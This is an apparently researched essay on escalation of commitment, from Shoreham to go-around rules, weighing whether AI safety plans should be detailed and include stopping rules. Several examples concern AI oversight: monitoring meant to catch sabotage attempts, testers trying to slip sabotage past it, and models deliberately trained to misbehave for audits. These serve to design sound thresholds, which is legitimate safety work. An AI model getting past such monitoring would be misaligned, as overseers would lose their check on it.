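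After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, federal regulators required evacuation plans for the area around each reactor. In 1983 Suffolk County decided that it could not safely evacuate the people near Shoreham, and the governor of New York backed the county. But the company had spent so much on the plant that abandoning it might have led to bankruptcy, and it could not count on charging its customers for a plant that never ran. The nuclear industry and the federal government also had reasons to want Shoreham open, because closing it might encourage opponents of reactors elsewhere. So the company finished the plant and ran low-power tests in 1985.

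The Long Island Lighting Company gave up on its Shoreham nuclear plant in 1989, under a deal in which New York State took over the plant for $1 and allowed rate increases that let the company recover much of its money. Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion and never sold any electricity commercially. The company had a new chief executive by then, who had not made the original decision, but the deal probably mattered more because it allowed the company to survive abandoning the plant.

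In the last years, the company's managers may not have been making a mistake, at least from the company's point of view. Better information about costs or demand would hardly have changed their minds by then, although it might have in the early 1970s. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* interprets the Anglo-French supersonic airliner Concorde similarly. The British government privately regarded Concorde as a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles kept either country from pulling out. Researchers tend to write about projects like these because they are extreme, so the cases give little idea of how often organizations persist with ordinary failing projects.

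### When persistence is rational

Critics of this literature argue that researchers are too quick to label persistence a bias. One of their reasons is that feedback is noisy. Suppose an investor starts out 90% sure that a project is sound, and that each quarterly report comes out badly 30% of the time for a sound project and 70% of the time for an unsound one. By Bayes' rule, if the reports are independent, the investor's confidence should fall as follows:

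| Bad reports in a row | Chance that the project is sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 79% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 23% |

Suppose too that every sound project succeeds, every unsound one fails, and the investor breaks even at a 25% chance of success, as in the earlier example. The investor should then carry on through three bad reports and stop at the fourth. This would look like escalation to an outsider, especially one who knows how the project ended. But if failure would be harmful enough to raise the break-even chance to 87.5%, the investor should stop after the first bad report.

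Past spending can also be evidence about a project's prospects. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes an argument by the economist Preston McAfee and colleagues that, other things equal, a project that has already absorbed more investment is usually closer to success. For example, suppose a project is equally likely to need any number of instalments from one to ten. The first instalment has a 10% chance of finishing it, but if six instalments haven't finished it, the seventh has a 25% chance. The sunk instalments still aren't a reason in themselves to continue, but they help the investor estimate how much is left to pay.

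This depends on the project being possible. If there was a 50% chance from the start that no amount of money would finish it, six unsuccessful instalments should lower the investor's estimate that it will ever work from 50% to about 29%. Research on making superintelligence safe looks more like this second case, because nobody knows whether a given method will work on systems more capable than today's.

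McAfee and colleagues also point to option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. A company that funds one more year of research can still continue or stop afterwards, whereas a company that dismisses its team may be unable to start again. Uncertain projects have more option value because they have more chance of turning out very well, and the company can drop them if they don't. An AI developer could reasonably continue a struggling line of safety research for this reason. The argument is much weaker for training or releasing a dangerous model, because continuing may be irreversible.

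Organizations may persist with failing projects even when no one has made a mistake. In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) simulated how managers recommit resources to a project. The simulation produced what looked like escalation without any errors in the decisions.

These objections are strongest against case histories and early experiments like Staw's, in which the right answer was unclear. They are weaker against the valve experiment because its participants had the expected value of both options and the sale price was guaranteed, yet about half still chose the worse option.

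### What a written plan could make worse

None of these experiments compared people who had a detailed plan with people who had a vague one, so the best available test of the argument against detail is to ask which causes of escalation a written plan could plausibly strengthen. A written plan is much more likely to strengthen some of them than others.

- Early optimism is the most likely. A detailed plan sets out reasons to expect success, and people who have worked through them may give later bad news too little weight. But writing an assumption down also makes it easier to check.
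- Self-justification could get worse if the plan names the people responsible for each decision, since they would have more to defend.
- Reputation matters mainly for plans that a company publishes. Outsiders can see when it departs from them, and may think less of it for doing so.
- Nearness to completion could become more tempting if the plan has numbered steps, because a team can see that only one or two are left.
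- Sunk costs and the wish to recover losses would mostly come from spending on staff, chips and data centres. Writing the plan costs little by comparison, though a plan that tells a company to buy hardware early would add to them.
- Political commitments would grow if the plan created contracts, jobs or allies that depended on its continuing. A treaty between governments could do this even if its wording were vague.
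- Continuing by default has a less obvious effect. Across four experiments, Feldman and Wong found less escalation when the project would carry on by itself and stopping it required action (*d* = 0.37), apparently because people who have had bad news want to do something. However, they asked every participant for a decision, and a laboratory whose plan simply rolls on to the next step may never ask anyone.

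## The objection that written detail is not what causes persistence

People who favour detailed plans can accept nearly all of the evidence from aviation and business and still doubt that detailed plans did much to make crews fly into storms or companies keep paying for hopeless projects. The main causes identified in that research are goals, spending and personal responsibility, and an organization can have all three without writing a plan.

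Staw's students escalated most when they had chosen the failing division themselves, and none of them had a plan to defend. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) repeated the experiment and found partial support for this effect of responsibility. Answers to the radar-plane question depended on past spending and how close the project was to completion. The crew at Little Rock was committed to landing, not to the details of their approach.

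An AI company that has bought $50 billion of chips and promised its investors superintelligence has strong reasons to keep going, whether its safety plan is one sentence or 200 pages long. Shortening the plan would not recover the money. If responsibility for the first decision is the problem, it would make more sense to have someone else make the later ones. Barton and colleagues found conditional support for this remedy.

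This objection is good but not decisive, because it shows that people persist without detailed plans, while the argument against detail requires only that they persist longer with them. Similarly, smoking causes lung cancer even though many people who have never smoked get it. Researchers on escalation have mostly varied spending and responsibility, so they could hardly have found an effect of detail.

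### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would give everyone the same goal and the same investment. Suppose 800 business students each run an imaginary company that is about to spend $10 million on a new product. A randomly chosen half write a detailed plan with steps, dates, assumptions and the people responsible. The others write only "make this product profitable", then spend the rest of the time on an unrelated writing task so that both groups put in the same effort. Every company then spends the $10 million in the same way. All the students read the same bad news, which makes selling the company worth more than continuing, and the researchers count how many in each group continue.

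The researchers would also need a version of the experiment where the news is only mildly bad and continuing is still the better choice. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a detailed plan makes people more stubborn in general or better at telling the two situations apart. They would also have to define "continuing" beforehand, because someone whose only aim is a profitable product can change everything about the product and still claim to be following the plan.

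The experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if 50% of students with a bare aim continued and 60% of those with a detailed plan did. The 50% figure is roughly the share who continued in the valve experiment, which had far fewer participants.

The nearest studies each cover part of this design. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer, who proposed the idea of if-then plans, and two colleagues ran something like it in miniature, with a maze and a one-line plan. A series of trials with startups involved real companies and real bad news, but the researchers gave both groups the same planning tools. It is easier to see what these studies contribute after splitting up the word "detailed", which can mean that a plan is

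- written down;
- public;
- specific about its steps;
- specific about its predictions, meaning what people should observe if the plan is working.

A plan can have any of these properties without the others. For example, a laboratory might circulate a private memo that lists every safety test in order but omits the expected results. Or its chief executive might announce in a speech that the laboratory's monitoring will catch 99% of sabotage attempts by next year, without explaining how.

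### Writing a plan down and arguing for it

Writing a judgement down does seem to make people hold on to it. In a 1955 conformity experiment, people judged the lengths of lines and then learned that the rest of the group disagreed. Those who had first written down their answers were less likely to go along with the group, even if they expected to throw the paper away. But the group was wrong, so people were right to keep their answers, and defenders of detailed plans want this kind of persistence.

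A written plan usually includes an argument that it will work, and that argument may contribute more to persistence than the writing does. In earlier escalation experiments, people who made the first choice often also had to justify it publicly, so it was unclear which of the two made them persist. *Escalating Commitment to a Failing Course of Action* (Bobocel and Meyer, 1994) separated choice from justification in a laboratory experiment and found that making the choice did not produce escalation unless people had also justified it.

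This experiment is probably the best evidence that a detailed plan could be harmful, since almost any serious safety plan contains a justification. However, a vague plan can come with a long justification too. A company that has pitched a one-line strategy to hundreds of investors has justified it hundreds of times. And a detailed plan could consist mostly of steps, assumptions and ways it might fail, with little advocacy. So the experiment is a reason to be careful about how people argue for a plan, but it is little evidence about how many steps the plan should have.

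### Publishing it

The evidence that publicity increases persistence is weaker than one might expect. Bobocel and Meyer found no significant difference between people who justified their choice publicly and those who did so privately.

In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested publicity more directly. They asked 1,589 American adults whether to finish a product when a rival already had a better one. Some read that another person would see their choice and then decide how much money to entrust to them. Their odds of continuing were not discernibly different from those of people who chose in private (about 5% higher, with a margin of error from 16% lower to 32% higher).

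The participants would have had a reason to persist in order to impress observers, who tend to trust people who carry on. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed others' standards so thoroughly that they follow them even in private.

A single choice with a few cents at stake is a poor model of a company that has defended its plan in public for years, as Shoreham's owners did. Publicity may well matter over that long, but these experiments don't show that it does.

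### Specifying the steps

Gollwitzer's maze experiment is the closest match to the test described above. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer write in *Goal Implementation* that all the participants aimed to find the shortest way through a series of mazes and knew that a green arrow would sometimes appear to mark a shortcut. Some also made an if-then plan to press a button quickly whenever they saw the arrow. The arrow turned out to be right only 30% of the time.

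People with an if-then plan were slower to give up on the arrow than people with only the goal, but the difference disappeared when the experimenter explicitly told participants that they were failing. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer suggest that a planned response comes so quickly that people don't reconsider it unless something prompts them to. A laboratory working through a numbered list of safety tests might likewise keep running a test that no longer produces useful information. If so, the laboratory might be able to fix the problem by getting clear feedback on whether the tests are working, without giving up its list.

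Another experiment found a different kind of rigidity. Participants had to fill in a questionnaire at the end of a session, and some made an if-then plan for doing so. Partway through, the researchers faked a computer crash, which left everyone with five minutes to spare. Of those who had only the goal, 57% used the time to fill in the questionnaire, compared with 34% of those with a plan. Nearly everyone noticed the opportunity, but 38% thought the experimenter would not want them to take it. When the researchers excluded those people, the difference between the groups disappeared.

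This kind of rigidity could be worse in a company, where employees may treat a plan as an order from their managers. But it should also be fairly easy to reduce, because managers can tell employees when they can depart from the plan.

The result that seems most worrying for AI safety is about attention. Participants listened to a story and tried to pick out every five-letter word. Some made if-then plans for two of the most common, "Laura" and "mouse". They caught those two words more often than other participants did but missed more of the remaining five-letter words. A team that plans to look for sabotage and theft might likewise become worse at noticing a danger not on its list. Clear feedback would not help much, because no one would know that anything had gone wrong. The laboratory might need a second team that works without the list.

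Other research on planning suggests that specific steps don't make people more attached to their goals. *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*, by Gollwitzer and Oettingen, cites a meta-analysis of 66 studies in which if-then plans had negligible effects on how committed people felt to their goals or how confident they felt about reaching them. The plans helped people act, but this effect disappeared when experimenters told people they no longer needed to reach the goal.

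Specifying the steps may even reduce early optimism, which seemed the most likely way for a detailed plan to cause escalation. Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe research by Kruger and Evans, who found that people predicted longer and less over-optimistic completion times after breaking a task into its parts. The effect was larger for more complex tasks. Someone who lists forty things that have to go right before superintelligence is safe could well be less confident than someone with only the general idea. But Kruger and Evans studied how long people thought a task would take, and breaking a task down might have a different effect on estimates of whether it will succeed.

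### Specifying the predictions

The startup trials provide the best evidence about predictions. The first, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), followed 116 Italian startups for about a year. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined it with three more trials, for a total of 759 firms.

In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned founders to one of two training courses. Both courses had the same number of sessions and covered the same tools, including a chart that divides a business into nine parts, such as customers, costs and sources of revenue. Both also taught founders to gather evidence with interviews, surveys and experiments. Founders in the control group could use these tools and methods as they liked. Instructors asked founders in the other group to set out a theory of why their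 business would work, derive hypotheses from it and test them.

For example, a founder in London who sold consumer electronics had a theory that customers wanted their problem solved and did not care about technical details. The founder tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others just as products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of the business.

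Research assistants then phoned the founders about every four weeks, for up to 16 months. By the end, 34% of the firms had given up their idea. The training in theories and tests raised that share as follows:

| Trial | Firms | Increase in share giving up (percentage points) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | 3.5 | 0.647 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | 9.6 | 0.044 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | 15.8 | 0.084 |
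| London, 2019 | 261 | 9.7 | 0.035 |
| All four | 759 | 9.8 | 0.001 |

The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the training had no effect. The original trial is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the combined result is fairly strong. Founders with the extra training also stopped about 2.7 weeks earlier on average.

Quitting more often would not be an improvement if founders were dropping good ideas. The revenue figures are weak evidence that they were not. Firms in the trained group earned about €7,000 more on average (*p* = 0.03), but a few successes could have moved the average a lot, because many firms earned nothing and one earned nearly €1.5 million. Trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to make exactly one major change to their product or target customers, and 3.7 points less likely to make more than two. So they do not seem to have become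 restless or to have quit at the first setback.

Camuffo and colleagues think the training made founders more aware of what could go wrong, and so raised the standard an idea had to meet. The founders had set out why their business would work, which is a kind of justification, and Bobocel and Meyer's result implies that this should have made them persist. Perhaps it mattered that they had also worked out how they might learn they were wrong.

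The trials don't show what would happen if someone added predictions alone to a plan. The trained founders had also spent weeks practising how to test their ideas, and the instructors knew which group they were teaching. Most of the firms were young and small, so their founders had much less to lose by stopping than an AI company would. Still, the trained founders quit more often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if spelling out an idea in detail generally made people cling to it.

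The argument against detail is therefore most plausible for a plan that contains a long justification and fixes every step but doesn't specify what would count as failure. It is least plausible for predictions, which a developer would probably also leave out if it kept its plan general to avoid escalation.

### How vagueness protects a plan from the evidence

Defenders of detail can also argue that vagueness itself helps a failing plan to survive, because hardly any observation counts against it. Suppose a laboratory's plan is "we will use AI to help with alignment". A more specific plan might be:

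> By the end of 2027, our AI system will find the flaw in at least 40 of 50 test models that a separate team has secretly trained to misbehave. It will wrongly flag no more than 2 of 50 normal models.

Here is how each version would fare under several outcomes:

| What has happened by the end of 2027 | General version | Dated version |
|---|---|---|
| The AI finds 44 flaws and wrongly flags one normal model | Fits | Fits |
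| The AI finds 25 flaws | Fits, since this is some help | Counts against it |
| The AI finds 45 flaws but wrongly flags 12 normal models | Fits | Counts against it |
| The AI finds no flaws but speeds up the researchers' coding | Fits | Counts against it |
| Nobody has built the test models | Fits, since there is no deadline | Counts against it |

Proof that AI slows every kind of alignment research could in principle count against the general version, but the laboratory could still reply that the next model will do better.

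The laboratory can also learn more from the version with a target. Suppose it is 60% confident at first that its approach works. The AI has a 90% chance of meeting the target if the approach works and a 30% chance if it doesn't, because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. By Bayes' rule, missing the target should reduce the laboratory's confidence to about 18%, and meeting it should increase it to about 82%. The general version implies only that AI will be of some help, which is almost certain whether or not the approach works, so seeing it help should leave the laboratory's confidence at 60%.

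Someone who prefers general plans could reply that the laboratory can run the same test without writing down a target. It can, and a result of 25 out of 50 would be just as informative to an impartial reader. But most of its readers will be the people who chose the approach. Without a written target, they can decide after seeing the result that finding half of the flaws is an encouraging start. That is harder if they wrote beforehand that they expected to find 40.

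A vague plan lets a team change its methods without having to admit that it failed. But the team can equally well carry on with its first approach, and nobody can point to a broken promise. Whether vagueness helps on balance probably depends on why teams persist. It gives a way out to teams that know their plan is failing and are too embarrassed to say so, but it also makes the evidence easier to misread. The flight simulator studies and the valve experiment suggest that misreading is the bigger problem, which favours writing the predictions down.

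Specific predictions can still go wrong. The laboratory might choose a test that has little to do with the real danger, or train its system to do well on that test and little else. After a bad result, its researchers could say that the planted flaws were unrealistically hard to find. They might also accept that they had missed the target and carry on anyway, as Shoreham's owners did after the plant had gone over budget and missed its opening date.

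## Experiments on review clauses and rules for stopping

A prediction in a plan does little good if the team can carry on unchanged when it proves wrong. People who want detailed plans with exits therefore propose adding review clauses or abandonment conditions. Psychologists have tested small-scale versions of both, mostly on students who had only a few minutes to become attached to a course of action.

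### Planning to switch and planning to think

Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) made the most direct comparison in *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*. They gave 183 people at the University of Hamburg a general knowledge test. Each person first chose whether to see one, two or three questions per screen, and wrote down why that strategy was the best. The researchers asked for this justification because Bobocel and Meyer had found that justifying a choice makes people cling to it. The strategies made no difference, and all the feedback they received was fake.

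Some participants then started the test straight away. Others first repeated to themselves the goal of working only with the best strategy. Two further groups repeated the same goal and added an if-then plan for responding to disappointing feedback. One of these groups planned to switch strategy, which is a small abandonment condition. The other planned to think about how the strategy had been going, which is a small review clause.

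Everyone appeared to score points on half of the first ten screens. On the next ten, some people appeared to score on nine screens and others on only one. Then a report arrived that covered just the first ten screens. It put everyone at the 65th percentile, on a scale where the 60th was "poor" and the 70th "moderate". Participants could now keep their strategy or change it, and these are the shares who changed:

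| Results since the first ten screens | No plan | Goal only | Plan to switch | Plan to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting worse | 39% | 39% | 58% | 70% |
| Getting better | 32% | 36% | 57% | 35% |

The disappointing report was already out of date, so it made sense to give more weight to the latest ten screens. People who had planned to think seem to have done this, since they changed strategy twice as often when their results were getting worse. People who had planned to switch changed about equally often whether their results were getting worse or better, so many of them dropped a strategy just as it seemed to be working. The goal alone made almost no difference, which is a bad sign for any safety plan that promises only to follow the best available approach.

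Each figure in the table comes from about 23 people. The evidence that recent results mattered more to people with a plan to think falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), and the gap between 58% and 70% could easily be due to chance. Over 40% of the people who had resolved to switch did not do so when the moment came, which suggests that an abandonment condition that nobody enforces may be much weaker than it appears.

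In an earlier pilot study, people with a plan to switch also changed strategy more often than those without one, although they were no more dissatisfied with their first strategy. The plan therefore seems to have prompted them to act without changing their opinion. Such a plan could help a team that already believes the bad news but can't bring itself to stop.

### Deciding under time pressure

Thinking takes time, which a laboratory in a crisis may not have. Henderson and colleagues looked at this in a second experiment, with 48 people at New York University. Participants imagined commuting to a new job by bus, train or car, and justified their choice to a boss who would pay half the fare. They then made a plan either to switch or to think if they got disappointing feedback about their punctuality. In the story they arrived late on five of the first ten days and seven of the next ten, and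 the boss complained. Half of them had 5.5 seconds to say how likely they were to change their means of travel, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | No time limit | 5.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to switch | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Plan to think | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Time pressure made people with a plan to switch much more likely to say they would change. People with a plan to think became slightly less likely to say so, but that drop could be chance. Henderson and colleagues explain this with an old idea from research on learning, that stress strengthens simple responses and interferes with complicated ones. Each group had only 12 people, there was no group without a plan, and nobody had to change a real commute. But the result fits airline practice, which is to set the limits for a landing well before the crew is busy flying it.

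Forethought similarly doubts Plan A's exit because a government might deliberate for days while the other side acted. A review clause would probably be the wrong device in that case. But most bad news about AI safety, such as a test result that a team can discuss for a week, should leave more time to respond.

### Firmness and judgement

An abandonment condition gives up judgement in exchange for firmness. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the alarm is false and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that over several years a laboratory gets 100 disappointing test results. Of these, 60 come from approaches that really are failing and 40 from sound approaches that had bad luck. If the laboratory's teams behaved like the participants in Hamburg, this is how many approaches they would drop:

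| | Failing approaches dropped (of 60) | Sound approaches dropped (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 23 | 13 |
| Plan to think | 42 | 14 |
| Plan to switch | 35 | 23 |
| Rule to switch that everyone obeys | 60 | 40 |

The plan to think does better than the plan to switch on both measures. A rule that everyone obeys is a stronger alternative. It would end 18 more failing approaches than the plan to think would, but also 26 more sound ones, so it would be better if continuing a failing approach were more than about 1.4 times as harmful as dropping a sound one.

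That condition is easy to meet if failure could be catastrophic, but much harder to meet if most alarms are false. If only 10 of the 100 bad results came from failing approaches, obeying the rule would end 3 more of them but also about 58 more sound ones. The harm from continuing a failing approach would then have to be nearly 20 times the harm from ending a sound one. A developer should therefore save its strictest rules for signals that rarely give false alarms, or for dangers serious enough to justify many false alarms.

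False alarms may also affect what people do next. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one too early had different effects on how far the managers escalated their commitment to a later project. A laboratory that had once halted good work because of a faulty test might well treat the next alarm differently, and the table doesn't account for this.

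### What reviewers need

A clause that only tells people to reconsider may achieve little. In Hamburg, the people who planned to think had a specific topic, how their strategy had been going. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017) tested a plan with no topic, in which participants resolved to deliberate thoroughly if the situation looked unfavourable.

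The first of their three experiments was a version of Staw's investment task with 83 people. Those who had planned to deliberate put slightly less of the second grant into the division they had chosen at the start (*p* = 0.098). However, the experiment found no sign that the plan worked differently after bad news than after good news (*p* = 0.57). The plan may have made people readier to change their minds whatever the evidence.

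The other two experiments used a simplified game of poker with real money. Players could see the computer opponent's cards as well as their own, so they could estimate their chances. They began each round with 310 points and could reveal five shared cards one at a time by paying 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 160 points. Players who dropped out lost the points they had already paid, while those who paid for all five cards and won received 620 points.

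In the first poker experiment, 63 students planned either to deliberate or to decide quickly and spontaneously when things looked bad. Those who planned to deliberate took longer over bad hands, and their decisions followed the odds more closely, but they didn't necessarily drop out at the right time. A player who has paid for four cards has spent 150 points and must pay another 160 for a chance at 620, so continuing is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above about 26%. Doerflinger and colleagues tested whether people dropped out more as their chances got worse, but did not compare their decisions with this break-even point.

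The second poker experiment, with 102 people, added a group that had only the goal of making money. People who planned to deliberate again followed the odds more closely than people who planned to be quick. The group without a plan fell in between, so the experiment is poor evidence that planning to deliberate is better than having no plan. The deliberators took 3.37 seconds over each decision on average, compared with 3.15 seconds for people without a plan, which left little extra time for a review.

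Reviewers may be less likely to put more money into a failing plan if they have a list or diagram of the factors involved. In *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, Pala, Vriens and Vennix asked students to imagine that they sat on the board of a supermarket chain and had supported a discount strategy that then did badly. They could invest up to €1 million more in it. Students who received only the bad news invested €624,000 on average. Those who also received a list of factors that mattered to the business invested €489,000, and those who received a diagram of how such factors affected one another invested €433,000. Only the diagram was clearly better than no aid, and it was not clearly better than the list.

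This is a modest argument for detail. A plan that sets out its assumptions and how they depend on one another would give reviewers something like that diagram, while reviewers of a general plan would have to work these out themselves. But the students were told that their diagram came from company research. People who draw a diagram of their own plan may leave out whatever makes it look weak.

### Groups that judge as outsiders

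A committee is more likely than one person to decide whether an AI company changes its plan. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) had groups of three students act as a city council committee paying for a new kindergarten. The groups made three investment decisions as the news got worse. At first there were four points in the project's favour and none against. By the end there was one in favour and three against, including oil contamination in the sandbox.

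In the first experiment, all 39 groups resolved to judge the project as neutral observers with no responsibility for the earlier decisions. Roughly half phrased this as an if-then plan tied to the moment of each decision, and the rest phrased it as a general intention. The groups with the if-then plan cut their spending after the first round, while the others kept theirs high. Since the resolution helped only when groups had also decided when to apply it, a review clause might work better if it specified the meeting at which the review would happen.

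The second experiment compared 46 groups. Some had the if-then plan, some had only the goal of making the best decision, and some had no instructions. Groups with the if-then plan kept their spending steady, while the others raised theirs as the project deteriorated. In the last round, groups with the plan spent less than groups with no instructions (*p* = 0.039), but the difference from groups with only a goal was less certain (*p* = 0.081).

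No group in either experiment invested less than half of its budget, the amount needed to continue the kindergarten as planned. The if-then plan restrained spending but didn't lead any group to pull out. Wieber and colleagues defend this as reasonable because nothing in the story suggested that the project was doomed. A similar compromise would be less reassuring for a dangerous AI system, because continuing to train it on a smaller budget might still be a mistake.

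### Who sets the rule

People often set limits for themselves. Henderson and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment in which 85% of participants did so without prompting. The evidence conflicts on whether such limits help.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six ways of getting people to put less money into a losing course of action. People later invested less if they had written down minimum targets and agreed to change policy if they missed them. Making failure less threatening also reduced later investment, as did telling people that others would judge them on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

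Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran similar experiments with senior executives, who had to decide whether to withdraw a failing new product. Executives who had chosen their own stopping rule at the launch were still strongly inclined to continue, and better information did not help much. Executives were less committed if they had agreed in advance to a rule set by someone else, and slightly less committed still if a new person made the decision. None of the five decision aids in the study eliminated the bias.

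The two studies may have reached different conclusions about self-chosen targets because Simonson and Staw measured how much people invested, while Boulding and colleagues measured whether they stopped. A target could well lead someone to spend less without leading them to stop, as happened with the kindergarten.

Another possibility is that executives who are confident at a launch choose a rule that only a disaster would trigger, or later find reasons why a missed target does not count. According to Pala and colleagues, the 1997 study showed that managers distort information to justify their commitment, and that they persist if they think they can control whatever is uncertain. Managers have less room to do this if someone else sets the stopping threshold. But Pala and colleagues also think a fixed stopping condition discourages people from finding out why a project is failing.

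The earlier result may also be unreliable. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one attempt to replicate Simonson and Staw's 1992 study, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021. They found no effect when they followed the original procedure as closely as they could, or when they tried a stronger version. Their two experiments concerned accountability (telling people what others will judge them on), so they are not direct evidence against minimum targets, but they are a reason to have less confidence in the 1992 study as a whole.

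Making failure less threatening also has mixed support. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested the related idea of reducing the risk that a project's failure carries. Their findings, from a working organization, did not support it.

An AI company that writes its own stopping conditions is in much the same position as the executives who chose their own rules. An outside body could set the conditions instead, but it would usually know less about the tests and might choose a threshold that meant little. As a compromise, the company could propose a condition, and outsiders could ask before training begins what result would trigger it and how likely that result is. If the company can't describe a plausible result that would make it stop, the condition is probably too lenient.

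### Near misses

A stopping rule can make people more likely to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 American business students a version of the valve case that Biyalogorsky and colleagues used. The company had forecast a market share of about 40%, but after two years it had 23.75%. Continuing was worth about $257,000 on average, while closing the product down would bring in about $669,000. Liang told some of the students that the product's market share had to be at least 25%.

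The product had missed that minimum, yet 73% of the students who knew about it chose to continue, compared with 51% of those who didn't know. Liang repeated the experiment with 129 more students, setting the minimum at 10% and the actual share at 9.5%. This time the instructions explicitly stated that the project should end if its share fell below the minimum. Still, 60% of students with the rule continued, compared with 43% of those without it, a difference that was only marginally significant.

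Liang thinks the minimum itself became a goal. A share of 23.75% looks bad next to a forecast of 40%, but it is just short of the 25% minimum, and people try harder when a goal is close. Students who had the rule did rate the product's performance as less bad and its target as easier to reach.

The company had set this rule, so a rule set by someone else does not always help. Boulding and colleagues may have found better results because their executives faced a clearer failure, but this is uncertain because Liang did not test a product that missed by a wide margin. It may also matter that the students were free to continue even after they read the rule and saw that the product had broken it.

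AI developers are likely to face near misses, because test results are noisy. In the earlier example, a laboratory will stop training if testers can slip sabotage past its monitoring system in more than 1% of attempts. If 12 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the laboratory has exceeded its limit, but a system that let through exactly 1% on average would do at least this badly about 30% of the time. The team could reasonably argue that it had been unlucky.

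The laboratory could settle that argument in advance by fixing the number of attempts and setting a threshold that allows for luck. For example, it could agree to stop if 16 or more of 1,000 attempts succeed. A system that lets through 1% on average would trigger this rule about 5% of the time, and one that lets through 2% would trigger it about 85% of the time. A team that got exactly 16 would still be tempted to ignore such a narrow failure, but it could no longer blame bad luck without reopening a question it had already answered.

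### Who applies the rule

Changing the decision maker was the most effective remedy that Boulding and colleagues tested, but only by a small margin. The remedy rests largely on Staw's finding about personal responsibility, which has not replicated consistently. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a failed replication from 2021 and records mixed results for *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2022).

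Liang's experiments also included students who had taken over the product from someone else. These are the shares of students who chose to continue:

| | Made the launch decision | Took over later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no rule | 67% | 35% |
| First experiment, minimum narrowly missed | 77% | 69% |
| Second experiment, no rule | 60% | 25% |
| Second experiment, minimum narrowly missed | 65% | 56% |

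Without a rule, newcomers were much more willing to stop, but most of that advantage disappeared when a minimum was narrowly missed. The rule itself seems to have encouraged them to continue. Combining a numerical limit with an independent judge may therefore not give the full benefit of both. Showing the newcomer the original forecast and the expected value of each option before mentioning the limit might help.

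Finding a newcomer could also be difficult in AI. The people who best understand a company's safety tests are often those who designed them, and an outside expert may already have praised the plan in public. A board member who had no part in the plan would be more independent but might have to rely on the people who wrote it to explain the test results.

A plan could also combine an abandonment condition with a review clause. A bad result would automatically halt training, and people who had not written the plan would then decide whether to resume. The halt would need no deliberation, so it could work under time pressure, and the reviewers could let a sound approach continue after a false alarm.

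None of these experiments tested that combination, and it has a weakness. If the reviewers behaved like the people in Hamburg who planned to think, they would still restart 18 of the 60 failing approaches in the example above. In those cases, the halt would prevent harm only while the review lasted. Restarting would also require action, and Feldman and Wong found that people escalated more when continuing a project required action. A sensible precaution would be to require new evidence before training resumes, such as a repeat of the failed test by a different team.

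## The go-around rule as a test of written stopping conditions

On every airline flight, the crew must go around, or abandon the landing, if the aircraft is outside stated limits at a set height above the airport. Airlines set these numerical limits in advance and train pilots to follow the rule, and flight recorders capture whether they do. The rule is probably the best field test of a written stopping condition, and most crews who are outside the limits at that height continue the approach anyway.

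Each airline sets its own limits. The version that the Flight Safety Foundation recommended in 2000 applies from 1,000 feet when pilots are flying on instruments in poor weather, and from 500 feet in clear weather. The aircraft must be

- on the correct path, needing only small corrections;
- no slower than its reference landing speed and no more than 20 knots faster;
- sinking at no more than 1,000 feet a minute;
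- set up for landing, with the wheels and flaps in position, suitable engine power and all checklists done.

A crew outside any of these limits below that height must go around immediately. The crew of Flight 1455 broke several at once, but most breaches are much smaller.

### How often crews obey

Blajev and Curtis (2017) combined figures from several earlier analyses in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a study for the foundation. About 4% of approaches were unstable, and crews broke off about 3% of those. At those rates, about 4,000 of every 100,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would break off about 120 of them and continue the other 3,880 or so to a landing.

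The study's overall go-around rate makes this more plausible. In data from almost 500,000 flights, crews went around for any reason on about one approach in 340, or 290 in 100,000. Even if all of these go-arounds had followed unstable approaches, crews would have broken off only about 7% of the 4,000 unstable approaches.

The rate depends on what counts as unstable. Most airlines require a go-around when the aircraft breaks a single limit, but many flight-data monitoring programs flag an approach only when it breaks two or more. Crews are presumably even less likely to go around for one small breach, so compliance with the rule as written may be below 3%.

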